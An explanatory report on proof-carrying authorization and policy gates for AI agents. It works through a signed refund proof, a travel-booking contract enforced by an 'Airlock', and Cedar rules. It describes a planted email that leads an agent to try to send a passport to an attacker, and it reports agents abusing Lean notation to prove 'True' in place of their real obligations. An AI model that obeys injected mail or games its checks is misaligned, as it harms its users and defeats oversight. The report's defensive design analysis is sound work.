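# Proof-carrying authorization for AI agents: when is it worth attaching a proof to an action?

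## What an agent's action can carry, and what a proof is

Proof-carrying authorization is a form of access control in which whoever requests an action supplies a formal proof that the rules permit it, and the program guarding the action only checks that proof. Appel and Felten (1999) devised it in *Proof-Carrying Authentication* for requests between computers run by different administrators, such as a request to read a file on someone else's server. In 2026 several groups adopted the idea, or at least its name, for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Such an agent can pay an invoice, delete a database or publish a document, and a malicious email can trick it into doing any of these when it shouldn't. One response is to require each risky action to come with a proof object, which is anything attached to the request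 that a separate program can check. Proof objects include derivations in a logic, pieces of cryptography and signed records of who approved what, and they serve quite different purposes.

### From a tool call to the world

A language model only produces text. When a shop's support agent decides to give a refund, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments (refund, order 7301, 180 euros). A surrounding program parses that text and sends a request to the payment service, which moves the money. The shop can install a gate along this path, a component that every protected action must pass through and that can stop the action before it takes effect. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate called the Airlock. The agent sends it a call together with a proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the call. Otherwise it runs nothing and returns an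 error message, like a compiler's, so that the agent can repair the proof or change its plan.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. One of its design principles is that the guard refuses by default and grants access only under stated conditions. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access may let requests through unnoticed for years. The guard therefore needs grounds for granting a request, and the lack of an objection is not enough. This matters even more with agents, because they put together requests that nobody foresaw when writing the list of forbidden ones.

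Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. This is hard to achieve for agents, because an agent with a command line can often reach the same service by several routes. *Kairos* (2026) criticises monitors placed where the surrounding program dispatches tools, because they see only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor sits lower down, where all input and output enters or leaves the agent's isolated environment. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) requires every path that can change a company's cloud infrastructure to reject any credentials except the broker's. Without some such arrangement, carrying proofs is pointless, because, as Gopalakrishna (2026) writes in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, "no proof system constrains an endpoint that remains reachable without one." If the support agent also holds a password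 for the payment provider's website, it can act there without presenting a proof, however good the proof checker is.

### Finding grounds and checking them

Most access control uses ordinary policy checks, in which the gate works out the grounds for allowing an action from rules, the request and the current state. Alternatively, the requester can supply the grounds. The simplest example is a capability, an unforgeable token whose possession authorizes a specific action. A formal proof carries more, because it contains the whole argument from the policy to the permission, in steps small enough for a program to verify.

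Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) observed in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* that justifying an access may take searches through databases and messages to distant servers, but that once the information is gathered, a very simple algorithm can check that it suffices. This is a reason to have the requester do the work and the gate only check the result. The large and complicated machinery that gathers the information and builds the argument can then stay outside the trusted computing base, which is all the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A fault in that machinery may deny access to a legitimate requester, but it cannot grant access to someone who isn't entitled to it. This is attractive for agents because the language model is the component that people least want to have to trust.

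A proof can be hard to find but easy to check. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this to a puzzle, which takes far less work to check than to solve, and say the same intuition is behind the P versus NP question in computer science.

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) built a system on this division of labour and called the method proof-carrying code. In their setting, an operating-system kernel, the program with full control of a machine, has to run machine code from an untrusted user. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, and the user attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it. The kernel uses the code to compute a logical statement that holds only if the code never breaks the policy. It then checks that the attached proof proves exactly that statement, and if so it runs the code with no further checks.

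In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word, and user code may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. A seven-instruction program adds one to the data word. The proof must show that, for all register values and memory states the kernel allows at the start, the addresses the program reads are readable and, if the tag is not zero, the address it writes is writable.

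Because the kernel derives this statement itself, an attacker gains nothing by tampering with the code or the proof. Altered code will very likely yield a different statement, which the old proof does not prove. An altered proof is either invalid or a proof of something else. An attacker who alters both and still passes the check has written code that obeys the policy, which is all the check is meant to ensure. Proofs are harder to find than to check. Necula and Lee's prover took five to ten seconds to find proofs that the kernel checked in one to three milliseconds, and when the prover got stuck, a programmer had to add more arithmetic rules to it.

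### A logic in which the server cannot decide alone

Proof-carrying code requires no cryptography and no outside authority, because everything the kernel needs is in the code. But whether an agent may make a refund depends on facts about other parties, namely which key belongs to whom and who has granted what. Appel and Felten extended the method to questions of this kind.

Designers of earlier systems had already used logic to explain such decisions. Taos, a distributed operating system, had a sound and expressive logic of authentication, but its designers wanted the server to decide each request itself. They therefore implemented only a decidable part of the logic, in which an algorithm can determine whether any statement is true. An application that needed a new kind of delegation needed new inference rules, and somebody had to show that those rules were sound before a server could rely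 on them. Appel and Felten chose a higher-order logic, which can quantify over statements and predicates themselves ("for every statement S, ..."). Users can define a new kind of delegation in this logic and prove its rules as lemmas from a small fixed set of basic rules. A server that has never met the definitions can still check the lemmas and then the proof. Appel and Felten expressed SPKI, an existing certificate framework, in this way, and a single proof could in principle combine its certificates with those of another framework.

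They gave up a decision procedure, meaning that no algorithm finds a proof of every true statement in their logic. A server given a set of certificates therefore cannot in general determine whether the certificates justify the request. The requester must instead find the proof and send it with the request, and checking that proof stays simple even in an undecidable logic. They conceded that a simple, decidable logic makes it easier to establish that Alice has no way at all to reach a certain file, and an administrator might well mind losing that.

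*An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Authorization* (Garg, 2007) gives a more practical reason than undecidability. Suppose a user may read a file as administrator, as its owner, or because the owner gave permission. The guard may have to try all three, whereas the user normally knows which applies. Checking the user's proof takes time proportional to its length. Finding a proof can still take several steps. *A Proof-Carrying Authorization System* (Bauer, Schneider and Felten, 2001) describes a student who wants to open a web page of exam answers. Her browser first fails to build a proof, so it requests the server's rules, which open the page to students of the course after 8 p.m. It then fetches a certificate of enrolment from the registrar and can build the proof. The same paper changed "authentication" to "authorization" in the method's name, because the method settles access and not identity.

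### A refund of 180 euros, line by line

Appel and Felten illustrate their logic with Alice, who wants to read a file on Bob's server, and Charlie, who certifies keys. The same argument works for the support agent, and four expressions are enough to state it.

A principal is anyone or anything that can make statements, such as a person, a company department or an agent. **P says S** means that S is among the statements P admits as true. It does not make S true. Lampson and colleagues gloss the word loosely: others may proceed as though P had uttered S, whether or not P did so literally. The remaining expressions build on it:

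- **P controls S** stands for (P says S) → S. If P says S, then S holds.
- **keybind(K, P)** stands for ∀S. (K signed S) → (P says S). Whatever the key K signs, P says.
- **trustedCA(C)** stands for ∀K. ∀P. (C controls keybind(K, P)). If C says that a key belongs to some principal, then it does.

The shop's gate starts with three assumptions, which make up its policy. The registry is the shop's office for issuing keys, and Kr is its key.

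- A1: trustedCA(Registry)
- A2: keybind(Kr, Registry)
- A3: ∀o. ∀n. (n ≤ 200) → (Support controls refund(o, n))

A3 lets the support agent refund any order o by any amount n up to 200 euros. (Bob's policy, in Alice's case, names one file and has no such limit.) The gate requires a proof of the statement refund(7301, 180). This statement is only a symbol in the logic, and the shop has programmed the gate to release the money once it is proved. The agent sends the request signed with its key Ks, a certificate signed by the registry stating that Ks is the agent's key, and the following proof.

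| Line | Statement | Grounds | What the checker verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ks signed refund(7301, 180) | the signed request | The signature fits key Ks and exactly this statement |
| 2 | Kr signed keybind(Ks, Support) | the key certificate | The signature fits key Kr and exactly this statement |
| 3 | Registry controls keybind(Ks, Support) | A1 | The line is A1 with Ks and Support filled in |
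| 4 | Registry says keybind(Ks, Support) | A2, line 2 | The key in line 2 is the registry's key in A2 |
| 5 | keybind(Ks, Support) | lines 3 and 4 | Both lines have the same principal and the same statement |
| 6 | Support says refund(7301, 180) | lines 5 and 1 | The key in line 1 is the key in line 5 |
| 7 | Support controls refund(7301, 180) | A3 | The line is A3 with 7301 and 180 filled in, and 180 ≤ 200 |
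| 8 | refund(7301, 180) | lines 7 and 6 | Principal and statement match, and this is the statement the gate required |

The checker searches for nothing. Every line names its grounds, and the work consists of verifying two signatures, comparing symbols and comparing two numbers.

Without the key certificate, line 2 has no grounds, so line 4 fails, and with it lines 5, 6 and 8. The proof still shows that some key signed a request for a refund and that the support agent would be entitled to one, but nothing connects the key to the agent. The agent cannot repair this by asserting line 5, because keybind(Ks, Support) is not among the gate's assumptions. Nor can it sign its own certificate, because line 4 needs the registry's key and the checker would find Ks instead. The gate refuses the request, although the agent may be genuine and the refund within the limit. A rejected proof shows only that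 this argument does not establish the permission, not that the policy forbids the action.

Line 1 fails if someone raises the amount to 190 euros after the agent has signed, and line 7 fails if the agent itself asks for 250. But if someone sends the valid package a second time, every line passes again, and the shop could pay twice. Bauer and colleagues dealt with stolen proofs by having the server put a hard-to-guess identifier into the statement the client must prove. In their system, a client may reuse its own proof for as long as the server keeps the identifier valid, which is harmless when the proof gives access to a web page. For a payment, the gate would have to retire each identifier after one use.

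The trusted computing base is small. Appel and Felten's inference rules took 46 lines, plus about a dozen for arithmetic, and the proof-checking algorithm they used took 1,540. The definitions of "controls" and "keybind" are outside the trusted computing base because the checker also verifies the lemmas about them, but the gate's three assumptions are inside it. The registry is inside it too, so if it certifies a thief's key as the agent's, the thief can produce a valid proof. The refund proof is eight lines long and involves no choices, so the gate could produce it from the request and the certificate. Any advantage of carrying a proof here must therefore come from something other than the difficulty of finding it.

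### Three things that go by the name of proof

The derivation above is a formal proof that the shop's policy and the two signatures together imply the refund. It does not establish that the customer sent the goods back, since no premise mentions goods, or that 200 euros is a sensible limit. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes the same point about its own machine-checked proofs about agent actions: even a proof that rests on no unproved axioms leaves open whether the conditions people wrote, such as "owner = user" or "older than 30 days", are adequate. If a customer's email tricks the agent into signing an undeserved refund of 180 euros, the eight-line proof is still valid.

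Cryptographers use the word "proof" differently. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of success. The payment service needs the amount of the refund to pay it, but an outside risk service that only confirms the refund is within the limit does not. Gopalakrishna's system handles a similar case, in which a client's order must stay under a cap. Applied to the refund, the prover would publish a commitment to the amount v, a value that fixes v without disclosing it: C = vG + rH, where G and H are public elements of a mathematical group and r is random. From C anyone can compute 200G − C, which is a commitment to 200 − v. The prover then shows that this hidden difference lies between 0 and 2³². For v = 180 the difference is 20. For v = 250 it would be −50, which in the group's arithmetic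 wraps around to a very large number outside the range, so the proof fails.

The proof thus shows the risk service that the committed amount is within the limit. Gopalakrishna states explicitly that the range proof cannot show whether this amount matches the one in the shop's order database. For that, the database has to sign the commitment, or something equivalent has to tie the two together. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes a broader cryptographic proof. It shows that a particular request from a particular agent satisfies a particular version of the policy in a given context, without revealing the agent's private attributes. The prototype does not yet implement the check on context.

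An evidence record is a structured account of who authorized an action, under which policy, with what approval and outcome. It does not derive the permission. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (PCAA), calls such a record a certificate. *Proof of Execution* (2026) uses "proof" for an attested record that ties an authorization to the path the action took through the gate and to its lasting effect. For the refund, the record might list the agent's request at 14:02, version 12 of the refund policy, a supervisor's approval, and a receipt in which the payment service states that it paid out 180 euros. Hashes or signatures let a later reader detect alterations. The record establishes that these parties reported these things, but not that the policy implied the refund, although an auditor can recompute the decision if the record includes the inputs. Unlike a formal or cryptographic proof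 made beforehand, the record can also cover the payment itself. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández insist that evidence of identity, of authorization and of execution supports different claims, and that one kind cannot stand in for another.

Designers of agent gates differ on which of these to require. Ciliberto and colleagues make the agent supply a formal proof for every call, so the gate only has to check it. In *Tether* (2026), a monitor for command-line agents, the gate decides from rules and observed behaviour, with no proof attached to the call. *Tether* uses formal proof only for properties of the program that makes the decision. Wang attaches an evidence record to each high-risk action, so that people can later establish who allowed it, on what basis and with what result.

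## The case for making the agent prove each action

The support agent's refund proof relied on a permission rule, written by someone at the shop, that let it refund up to 200 euros on any order. In Ciliberto and colleagues' scheme, the people who rely on an agent instead sign a contract that states what must stay true while the agent works, for instance that its total spending never exceeds a budget. Nobody has to list the permitted actions, but before each action the agent must prove that the action keeps the contract's conditions true. The case for carrying proofs is strongest here, because finding such a proof may take real work, unlike finding the refund proof.

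The scheme covers both a person who delegates to their own assistant and a client who hires an agent that another company built and runs. The hired agent may favour its owner's products. The client cannot inspect it, and neither training nor written instructions guarantee that it will comply. The law helps only partly, because it does not generally treat an agent as a legal person, and compensation from the company behind it comes after the harm. The client and the company therefore let the Airlock enforce their agreement. A third party can host the Airlock, and both sides verify which software it runs before they sign.

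### What the contract contains

A contract describes the world through states, where a state is a snapshot of everything that matters to the agreement, as the tools would report it: the money committed so far, the documents sent, the bookings and the time. The clauses form a condition C, and C(s) holds if state s complies with them.

Each tool has a model of what it can do, given as a relation D(i, s, s′) that holds if a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through state s′. This covers intermediate states as well as the final one, including changes that other people cause during the call, such as a new email or a hotel's cancellation. A model can be crude. For a remote booking service whose code outsiders can't read, it may admit every answer that the service's specification allows. Admitting states that never occur does no harm to safety, but the model must include every state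 that can occur.

The contract also specifies a view, the part of the state that the agent sees. Some requirements, such as a hotel being suitable for a family, are hard to express as formulas, so the parties can appoint an expert to judge them. The expert may be a person or a language model with a fixed prompt, and the parties agree to treat its verdict as true.

The clauses must also hold between calls, so the contract includes a control routine that only the Airlock can run. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a company that lets an agent run cloud computing jobs within a budget B. The bill grows even when the agent makes no requests, so a gate that acts only on requests would miss an overrun. Stopping the jobs takes time, and they keep costing money until they stop. The clause is therefore b + rh ≤ B, where b is the bill so far, r the highest rate at which it can grow, and h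 the time a shutdown may still need. With a budget of 100 euros, a rate of 2 euros a minute and a shutdown time of five minutes, the clause keeps 10 euros in reserve. If the control routine checks the bill once a minute, it must stop the jobs when the bill passes 88 euros, because waiting another minute could use up part of the reserve.

### The statement the agent has to prove

Suppose the agent requests a call with input i after seeing the view v. The Airlock demands a proof of the following statement, the obligation:

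∀s. (Active(s) ∧ View(s) = v ∧ C(s)) → (∃s′. D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′. D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

The condition applies to every state in which the contract is running, the clauses hold, and the agent would see exactly what it sees now. From each such state, the tool's model must cover the call, and every state the call may pass through must satisfy the clauses.

Hidden information makes this harder to prove. If the view left out how much the agent had already spent, the agent would have to show that a booking was safe for every past total the contract allows. One of those totals is the full 2,000 euros, so no booking that cost anything would pass. But the agent can assume that the clauses currently hold, because the proofs for earlier calls have kept them true.

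Requiring the model to cover the call prevents the agent from running a call whose effects nobody has specified. If a model admitted no state for some input, "every admitted state satisfies the clauses" would be vacuously true, and the agent could run the call. The parties can also use this requirement to attach preconditions to a tool. They delete from the tool's model every starting state in which the precondition fails, so a call from those states has no valid proof.

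The agent names the tool, the input and the view it relied on, and attaches a proof. The Airlock builds the obligation, which is the statement to be proved, from the contract, as the kernel in proof-carrying code does from the program, so the agent cannot prove something easier instead. Ciliberto and colleagues use the proof assistant Lean, a system for writing definitions and proofs that a small program then checks. Lean lets users define notation, so an agent could write a macro that turns an obligation that looks right on the page into "True", and then prove "True" instead. Agents have exploited notation this way in a system for submitting Lean proofs. The Airlock can avoid the problem by building the obligation directly in the internal language of Lean's checker, where user-defined notation has no effect.

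The world may change after the agent sees a view and before its call runs. The agent therefore states how many control steps its proof allows for, and the proof must cover every state the world could reach in that many steps. If a contract's models let a price rise by 2 euros per step and the agent allows for ten steps, it has to prove that the call is safe even if the price rises by 20 euros. The Airlock refuses the call if it hasn't run within the stated number of steps. It also discards an accepted proof after one use, so the same proof can't authorize the repeated refund request from the previous section.

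### Three nights and a visa

The worked example in Ciliberto and colleagues is a contract between a family and a travel agency. The agency's agent has to book a hotel for three nights and obtain a visa. The clauses are:

- spent ≤ 2000, where "spent" counts all commitments in euros, including fees
- disclosed ⊆ {consulate}, so that nobody but the consulate receives the passport
- rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booking (h, n, m), meaning hotel h on night n for at most m euros

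The agent sees all the records and messages but not the contents of the passport, which the Airlock keeps. The Airlock also holds the agency's 300-euro fee in escrow. A language model chosen by both sides rates hotels from photos and reviews.

The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for 260 euros. The price is acceptable, but the hotel has no rating yet. The booking tool's model allows a state in which the records contain a booking at the Belvedere, and the third clause fails in that state. The obligation is therefore false, so a sound checker will reject any proof of it. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first verdict for each combination of hotel and evidence.

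It then has the Hotel Aurora rated. The hotel gets an 8, and the agent requests a booking there for the first night at 900 euros. So far the records show no spending, bookings or disclosures. Suppose that, in the booking tool's model, the records either stay the same or gain the booking and its amount. If they stay the same, the clauses hold because they held before. If the booking is added, spending is 900, below 2,000, the passport has not been disclosed, and the only booking is at a hotel rated 8. None of the clauses refer to the passport's contents, which the agent cannot see. So the obligation is true, and Lean's standard automation can handle proofs of this kind.

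Next the agent downloads its email and finds a message, supposedly from the visa office, that tells it to send the passport to x@visa.io. The agent obeys and requests the call. The tool's model allows a state in which that address has received the passport. The second clause fails in that state, so the Airlock refuses the call, even though it cannot recognize the email as an attack. The agent cannot send the passport by another route either, because it never holds the file and every tool that can send the file records the recipient.

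None of these decisions requires a theorem prover. Ciliberto and colleagues show that for a simple tool that sends documents, the obligation reduces to checking whether the document and recipient are on a list. An ordinary policy check with the right rules would have refused the same calls, but here nobody had to write those rules because the Airlock derived the obligations from three clauses and the tool models.

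### What the proofs guarantee

The commitment theorem states that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. Ciliberto and colleagues prove it by induction over the Airlock's operations. The control routine can start the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. Suppose the clauses hold when a call begins. The checker has accepted a proof of the call's obligation, so the obligation is true, and it covers the state in which the call begins. Every state that the tool's model allows therefore satisfies the clauses. Those states include every state the call actually passes through, so the clauses hold during the call and at its end, where the next operation begins. The argument does not depend on how the agent chose its call or found its proof.

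So far the theorem covers only records, but a family cares about the money that leaves its account. Two further assumptions connect the records to the money. The first, fidelity, is that the records continue to describe the world correctly. The second, adequacy, is that if the records are compliant and correct, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended.

A payment ledger shows what it takes to establish them. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction to the provider, it enters the instruction's limit in the ledger, and it never lowers or deletes an entry. For each instruction j, let aⱼ be the amount charged, uⱼ the limit the provider has issued, and rⱼ the limit in the ledger. Then aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ at all times, provided that the provider respects its own limits and accepts no charge without an instruction. Total charges therefore never exceed the ledger total, which the clause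 keeps within the budget. If the Airlock entered payments only when a receipt arrived, the provider could charge money before the ledger recorded it.

The last assumption, isolation, extends the guarantee to every agent. Under isolation, the agent can affect the world only through its requests to the Airlock. Engineers can therefore study the tools and services without the agent, and their results still hold when the agent is added.

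| Assumption | What it requires | In the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements | No proof gets an unrated hotel through |
| Coverage | The models include every state that a call can really pass through | The booking tool's model includes bookings still in progress |
| Start and control | The control routine starts the contract only in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between calls | It closes the contract before the 30-day deadline passes |
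| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call that the proof concerns, and at most once | Nobody can change the hotel or the amount after the check |
| Fidelity | The records keep describing the world correctly | Hotels keep the rooms that the records list as held |
| Adequacy | Compliant records imply the protection that the parties want | Commitments of at most 2,000 euros mean the family pays at most 2,000 |
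| Isolation | The agent acts only through the Airlock | The agent has no other access to the passport or the payment account |

The first four assumptions establish compliance in the records, fidelity and adequacy extend it to the world, and isolation makes it independent of the agent. None of the seven concerns the agent's intentions or competence, so a company can replace the agent with a newer or less trustworthy one without redoing the analysis. This is especially useful when models change every few months. The definitions and theorems are written in Lean, so a machine has checked that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The parties still need evidence that the assumptions hold, for example that a given hotel keeps its rooms, or somebody who accepts liability if they don't. The section on security covers how such assumptions fail in practice.

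Under a second theorem, on completion, the contract ends in at most one of three ways. It is void if the conditions for starting were never met. It settles if the agent proves that the goal holds, which in the example means confirmed bookings for all three nights and a visa. Or the control routine terminates it and refunds the escrow, for instance if the consulate refuses the visa or the deadline arrives. The goal is a precondition of the settlement tool, so the agency's agent has no valid proof if it asks for its 300 euros while the visa is still pending. Once the visa is granted, the agent can prove the goal, and the Airlock pays without asking the family, so the family cannot withhold the fee. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will ever reach the goal, or that the bank will complete the transfer. A deadline is easier to guarantee, because the parties can write a clause that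 requires settlement or termination to begin in time.

Of the assumptions, adequacy depends most on whoever writes the contract. If a contract asks for a flight and a hotel but does not say that their dates must match, every call can pass and the trip can still be useless. Ciliberto and colleagues propose having AI "formalizers" draft clauses and search for absurd outcomes that the contract would allow, so the parties can see them before signing. They have not tested how well this works.

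### Conditions in place of permission rules

The main argument for making the agent prove each action is that people can describe unsafe outcomes more reliably than they can list the actions that lead to them. Everybody can say that a crash is an unsafe state for a self-driving car, but it is much harder to list the situations in which accelerating, braking or steering leads to one. A permission policy has to contain that list in some form. If the policy is too loose, it permits actions that cause crashes, even when the gate enforces it perfectly, and if it is too strict, the car refuses safe manoeuvres. With a contract, a person states the safety condition and describes the tools, and the agent has to show that the particular action it has chosen meets the condition.

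The travel budget shows how a rule can be too strict. A policy author might cap each of the three nights at 600 euros, which keeps the total within budget at 1,800. But this rule would block the Aurora at 900 euros for the first night, even if the agent could find two more nights at 500 each and spend 1,900 in total. The contract lets the agent choose how to divide the money among the nights.

A competent author would write a better rule, which allows a booking if the amount already committed plus the new amount is at most 2,000. Ciliberto and colleagues grant this, and observe that the better rule is the obligation, worked out by hand. A policy engine can enforce it wherever an algorithm can decide it. So for budgets, the scheme's advantage is that it derives the rule automatically. A gate could do the same derivation and decide the result itself, without a proof from the agent.

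That option is unavailable when the obligation is undecidable. Suppose a clause required every script that the agent installs on a server to finish running, whatever input it receives. Computer scientists proved long ago that no program can determine this for all scripts. A policy engine could enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on open-ended loops, but it would then refuse some scripts that always finish. The agent that wrote such a script may be able to explain why it finishes, perhaps because a counter drops with every round and the loop ends at zero. It can put that explanation into a proof, and the Airlock only has to check the steps.

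Ciliberto and colleagues generalize this. A gate is safe if it admits a call only when the call's obligation holds, meaning that the call would keep the clauses true from every state the agent cannot rule out. If a contract's obligations are undecidable, a safe gate that always reaches a decision must refuse some call whose obligation holds, because otherwise it would be a procedure for deciding the obligations. An agent under a policy that somebody has proved safe can move to the Airlock and still make every call the policy permits, because it can prove each call's obligation by evaluating the policy's rule and applying the general safety proof.

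The result is correct, but it supports the Airlock less than it may seem to. The Airlock also blocks safe calls when nobody finds a proof in time, and with undecidable conditions some true obligations may have no proof in the checker's logic. The result also holds only relative to the models, so an overcautious model still blocks harmless calls. And it matters in practice only if people want undecidable clauses. Checking the travel contract, the payment ledger and the cloud budget takes only arithmetic and look-ups. Even the expert's judgement of a hotel becomes a look-up once the Airlock has recorded the rating. The script example shows that undecidable clauses can arise naturally, most obviously where agents write code, but nobody has measured how common they are.

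A weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on undecidability. Some questions are decidable in principle but take a long search to answer. If an action carries a proof, the solver that found the proof can stay outside the trusted computing base.

### Six permitted queries

The travel contract's state includes the amount already spent because a single booking can't show whether total spending will stay within budget. Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026) base their whole case in *No Certificate, No Execution* on this dependence on history. Their unit of certification is the trace, a record of the steps an agent intends to take and the tool calls, evidence, approvals and calculations associated with them. The agent proposes a trace. A component called the Permissibility Machine then certifies it, rejects it or passes it to a higher authority, and a separate executor runs only certified traces.

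Their main example is a database of sensitive records. Each query by a certain user is permitted on its own, but a privacy policy allows at most five in a given period. A trace with six queries in that period therefore breaks the policy, even though it contains no forbidden step. They give a similar example from finance, where a fund may buy up to 10 per cent of its portfolio in one order but must keep its exposure to any sector to at most 20 per cent. Three orders of 10 per cent in the same sector would each pass the check on single orders, but together they would bring the fund's exposure to 30 per cent.

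These examples rule out a gate that checks each action with no memory of earlier ones, but they don't show that the agent should supply a proof. A counter in the gate would catch the sixth query, and Liu Yanglet and colleagues themselves say that a certifier can enforce a five-query limit only if it remembers the count. In a contract of the kind described above, the state would include the count, "count ≤ 5" would be a clause, and the obligation for the sixth query would be false.

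The framework rests on four axioms. First, a policy determines a set of permissible traces. Second, certification is sound, so every certified trace is permissible. Third, the executor runs only certified traces. Fourth, what actually happens must conform to the certified trace in a way that keeps it permissible, or else the executor halts, rolls back or calls for help before anything irreversible happens. The second and third axioms together prove the safety theorem, that every trace submitted for execution is permissible. The fourth extends this guarantee to the events that actually occur.

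The theorem follows at once because the second axiom assumes the difficult part. Anyone who could build a sound certifier for a bank's payment rules would already have solved most of the problem. The commitment theorem also has strong assumptions, but there the gate's soundness is derived from a sound proof checker, a small program that logicians understand well, and from claims about particular tools that engineers can examine one by one.

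Liu Yanglet and colleagues also leave open what a certificate is. The Permissibility Machine may be a policy engine, a proof checker, a cryptographic system or a human reviewer, and the certificate may combine items such as a scoped credential, a fresh approval and a calculation that others can repeat. In this report's terms, some of these are formal proofs and many are evidence records. They require only that the agent not certify itself, since a fluent explanation of why a payment is fine does not count as a certificate. A formal proof from the agent meets this condition because a separate checker verifies it without relying on the agent's word.

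The most useful contribution from Liu Yanglet and colleagues may be a formula for the share of proposed traces that run. It equals 1 minus the share that are impermissible, minus the share that are permissible but fail to get a certificate, plus the share that are impermissible but get one anyway. Suppose an agent proposes 100 traces, of which 20 are impermissible, and a sound certifier fails to certify 30 of the other 80. Then 50 run, all of them permissible, and the agent has lost more than a third of its legitimate work. The safety theorems of both schemes do not address this loss, since even a certifier that rejects everything is sound. Liu Yanglet and colleagues do not estimate it either, as their paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiments.

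### Who finds the proof, and at what cost

A system can keep the formal check without making the agent search for a proof. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes this for financial agents. Compliance officers write rules in English, such as a ban on trades above 10 per cent of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system made by the company Harmonic, translates them into Lean. When the agent wants to trade, a program called the orchestrator intercepts the request, adds the current figures and states the claim that the trade satisfies the rules. If Lean verifies the claim, the trade goes ahead. As in the Airlock, the agent cannot choose an easier claim, because the orchestrator states it. But the agent attaches no proof, and Lean's automation has to find one on the gate's side, so the design works like a policy check that uses a theorem prover.

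It also treats a claim that Lean fails to prove as refuted, although a failed proof search does not show that the claim is false. The advertised speed of five microseconds per decision comes from a different system, a Lean model of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. Amazon's engineers measured it as the average time to evaluate a test input, which involves no proof search. Rashie names the translation from English as the main weakness. If an attacker gets the translator to map a forbidden action onto the symbol for a permitted one, Lean will correctly verify the wrong claim. The proposed remedy is a fixed table that ties financial terms to Lean symbols. The rollout plan begins with a trial phase in which people compare Lean's verdicts with those of human reviewers.

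Ciliberto and colleagues leave the agent to find proofs, using Lean's automation, its own language model or a separate prover. They expect routine obligations to be easy to prove. For example, the developers of a payment tool could prove once that a call never costs more than its stated limit, and agents could reuse that lemma in every budget proof. Harder obligations may require reasoning about hidden facts and many possible outcomes, and a proof is useless if it arrives after the allowance of control steps has run out. An agent that cannot find proofs does no harm but also gets no work done.

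How often this would happen is unknown, because they have not measured how much work it takes to find proofs. The session with the two hotels is an illustration with schematic proofs, not a benchmark. They say an evaluation should record how long proofs take to find and to check, how often agents can reuse lemmas, how many requests expire before approval, and the total cost compared with other safeguards on the same tasks. It should also report completed tasks alongside violations and refusals, so that a gate which refuses everything does not score best.

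## The case for letting the gate decide without a carried proof

In the travel contract, the agency's agent has to find a proof before it can book a hotel, although the Airlock could decide whether to allow the booking with a sum and a look-up. The argument against requiring a proof starts from cases like this. If an algorithm can decide whether the policy permits a request, and the gate has the facts the algorithm needs, the gate can compute the verdict itself. A proof from the agent doesn't change that verdict, and the action has to wait while the agent looks for one. If the agent sends a malformed proof, or none, the gate refuses the action even if the policy permits it. The gate also needs software to read and check proofs, and this software is part of the trusted computing base. A gate that evaluates rules has to rely on its evaluator instead, but for a rule such as "at most 200 euros"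 the evaluator only makes a few comparisons.

### The refund as a policy check

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gate of this kind, which sits between a company's agents and their tools. It checks every call that passes through it against access rules written in Cedar. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives example rules for refunds. Adapted to the shop's support agent, they are:

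- Permit the support agent to refund an order if the amount is at most 200 euros.
- Forbid the refund if the order is more than 90 days old.

Suppose the agent requests a refund of 180 euros on order 7301, which is 30 days old. The gate then takes four steps:

1. It verifies the login token that came with the request and reads from it who is asking.
2. It reads the name of the tool and the inputs from the call: a refund, order 7301, 180 euros, 30 days old.
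3. It evaluates each rule. The permit rule applies, because the support agent is asking and 180 ≤ 200. The forbid rule does not apply, because 30 is less than 90.
4. It combines the results. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. The refund goes ahead.

The gate would refuse a refund of 250 euros because no permit rule would apply. It would also refuse a refund if the order were 100 days old, because a forbid rule always outranks a permit rule. The sequence of the rules makes no difference.

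The login token connects the request to the support agent, as the first six lines of the refund proof do, and the comparison of 180 with 200 is line 7. The agent has supplied only its credentials and the call.

The weak point of this check is the order's age. In AWS's example, the order date is one of the call's inputs, which the language model writes. If the model gives a wrong date, an old order can get past the 90-day rule. AWS points out the difference in another rule, where the customer's tier comes from the login token, which the model cannot alter, and the quantity comes from the model. AWS's *policy schema constraints* confines rules largely to these inputs and to tags on the user, so a rule can't look up the date in the shop's database, and the refund tool would have to do that. Making the agent prove the refund would not solve this, since "the order is 30 days old" would be a premise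 of the proof, and somebody other than the agent would have to vouch for it.

### Rules that a program can analyse

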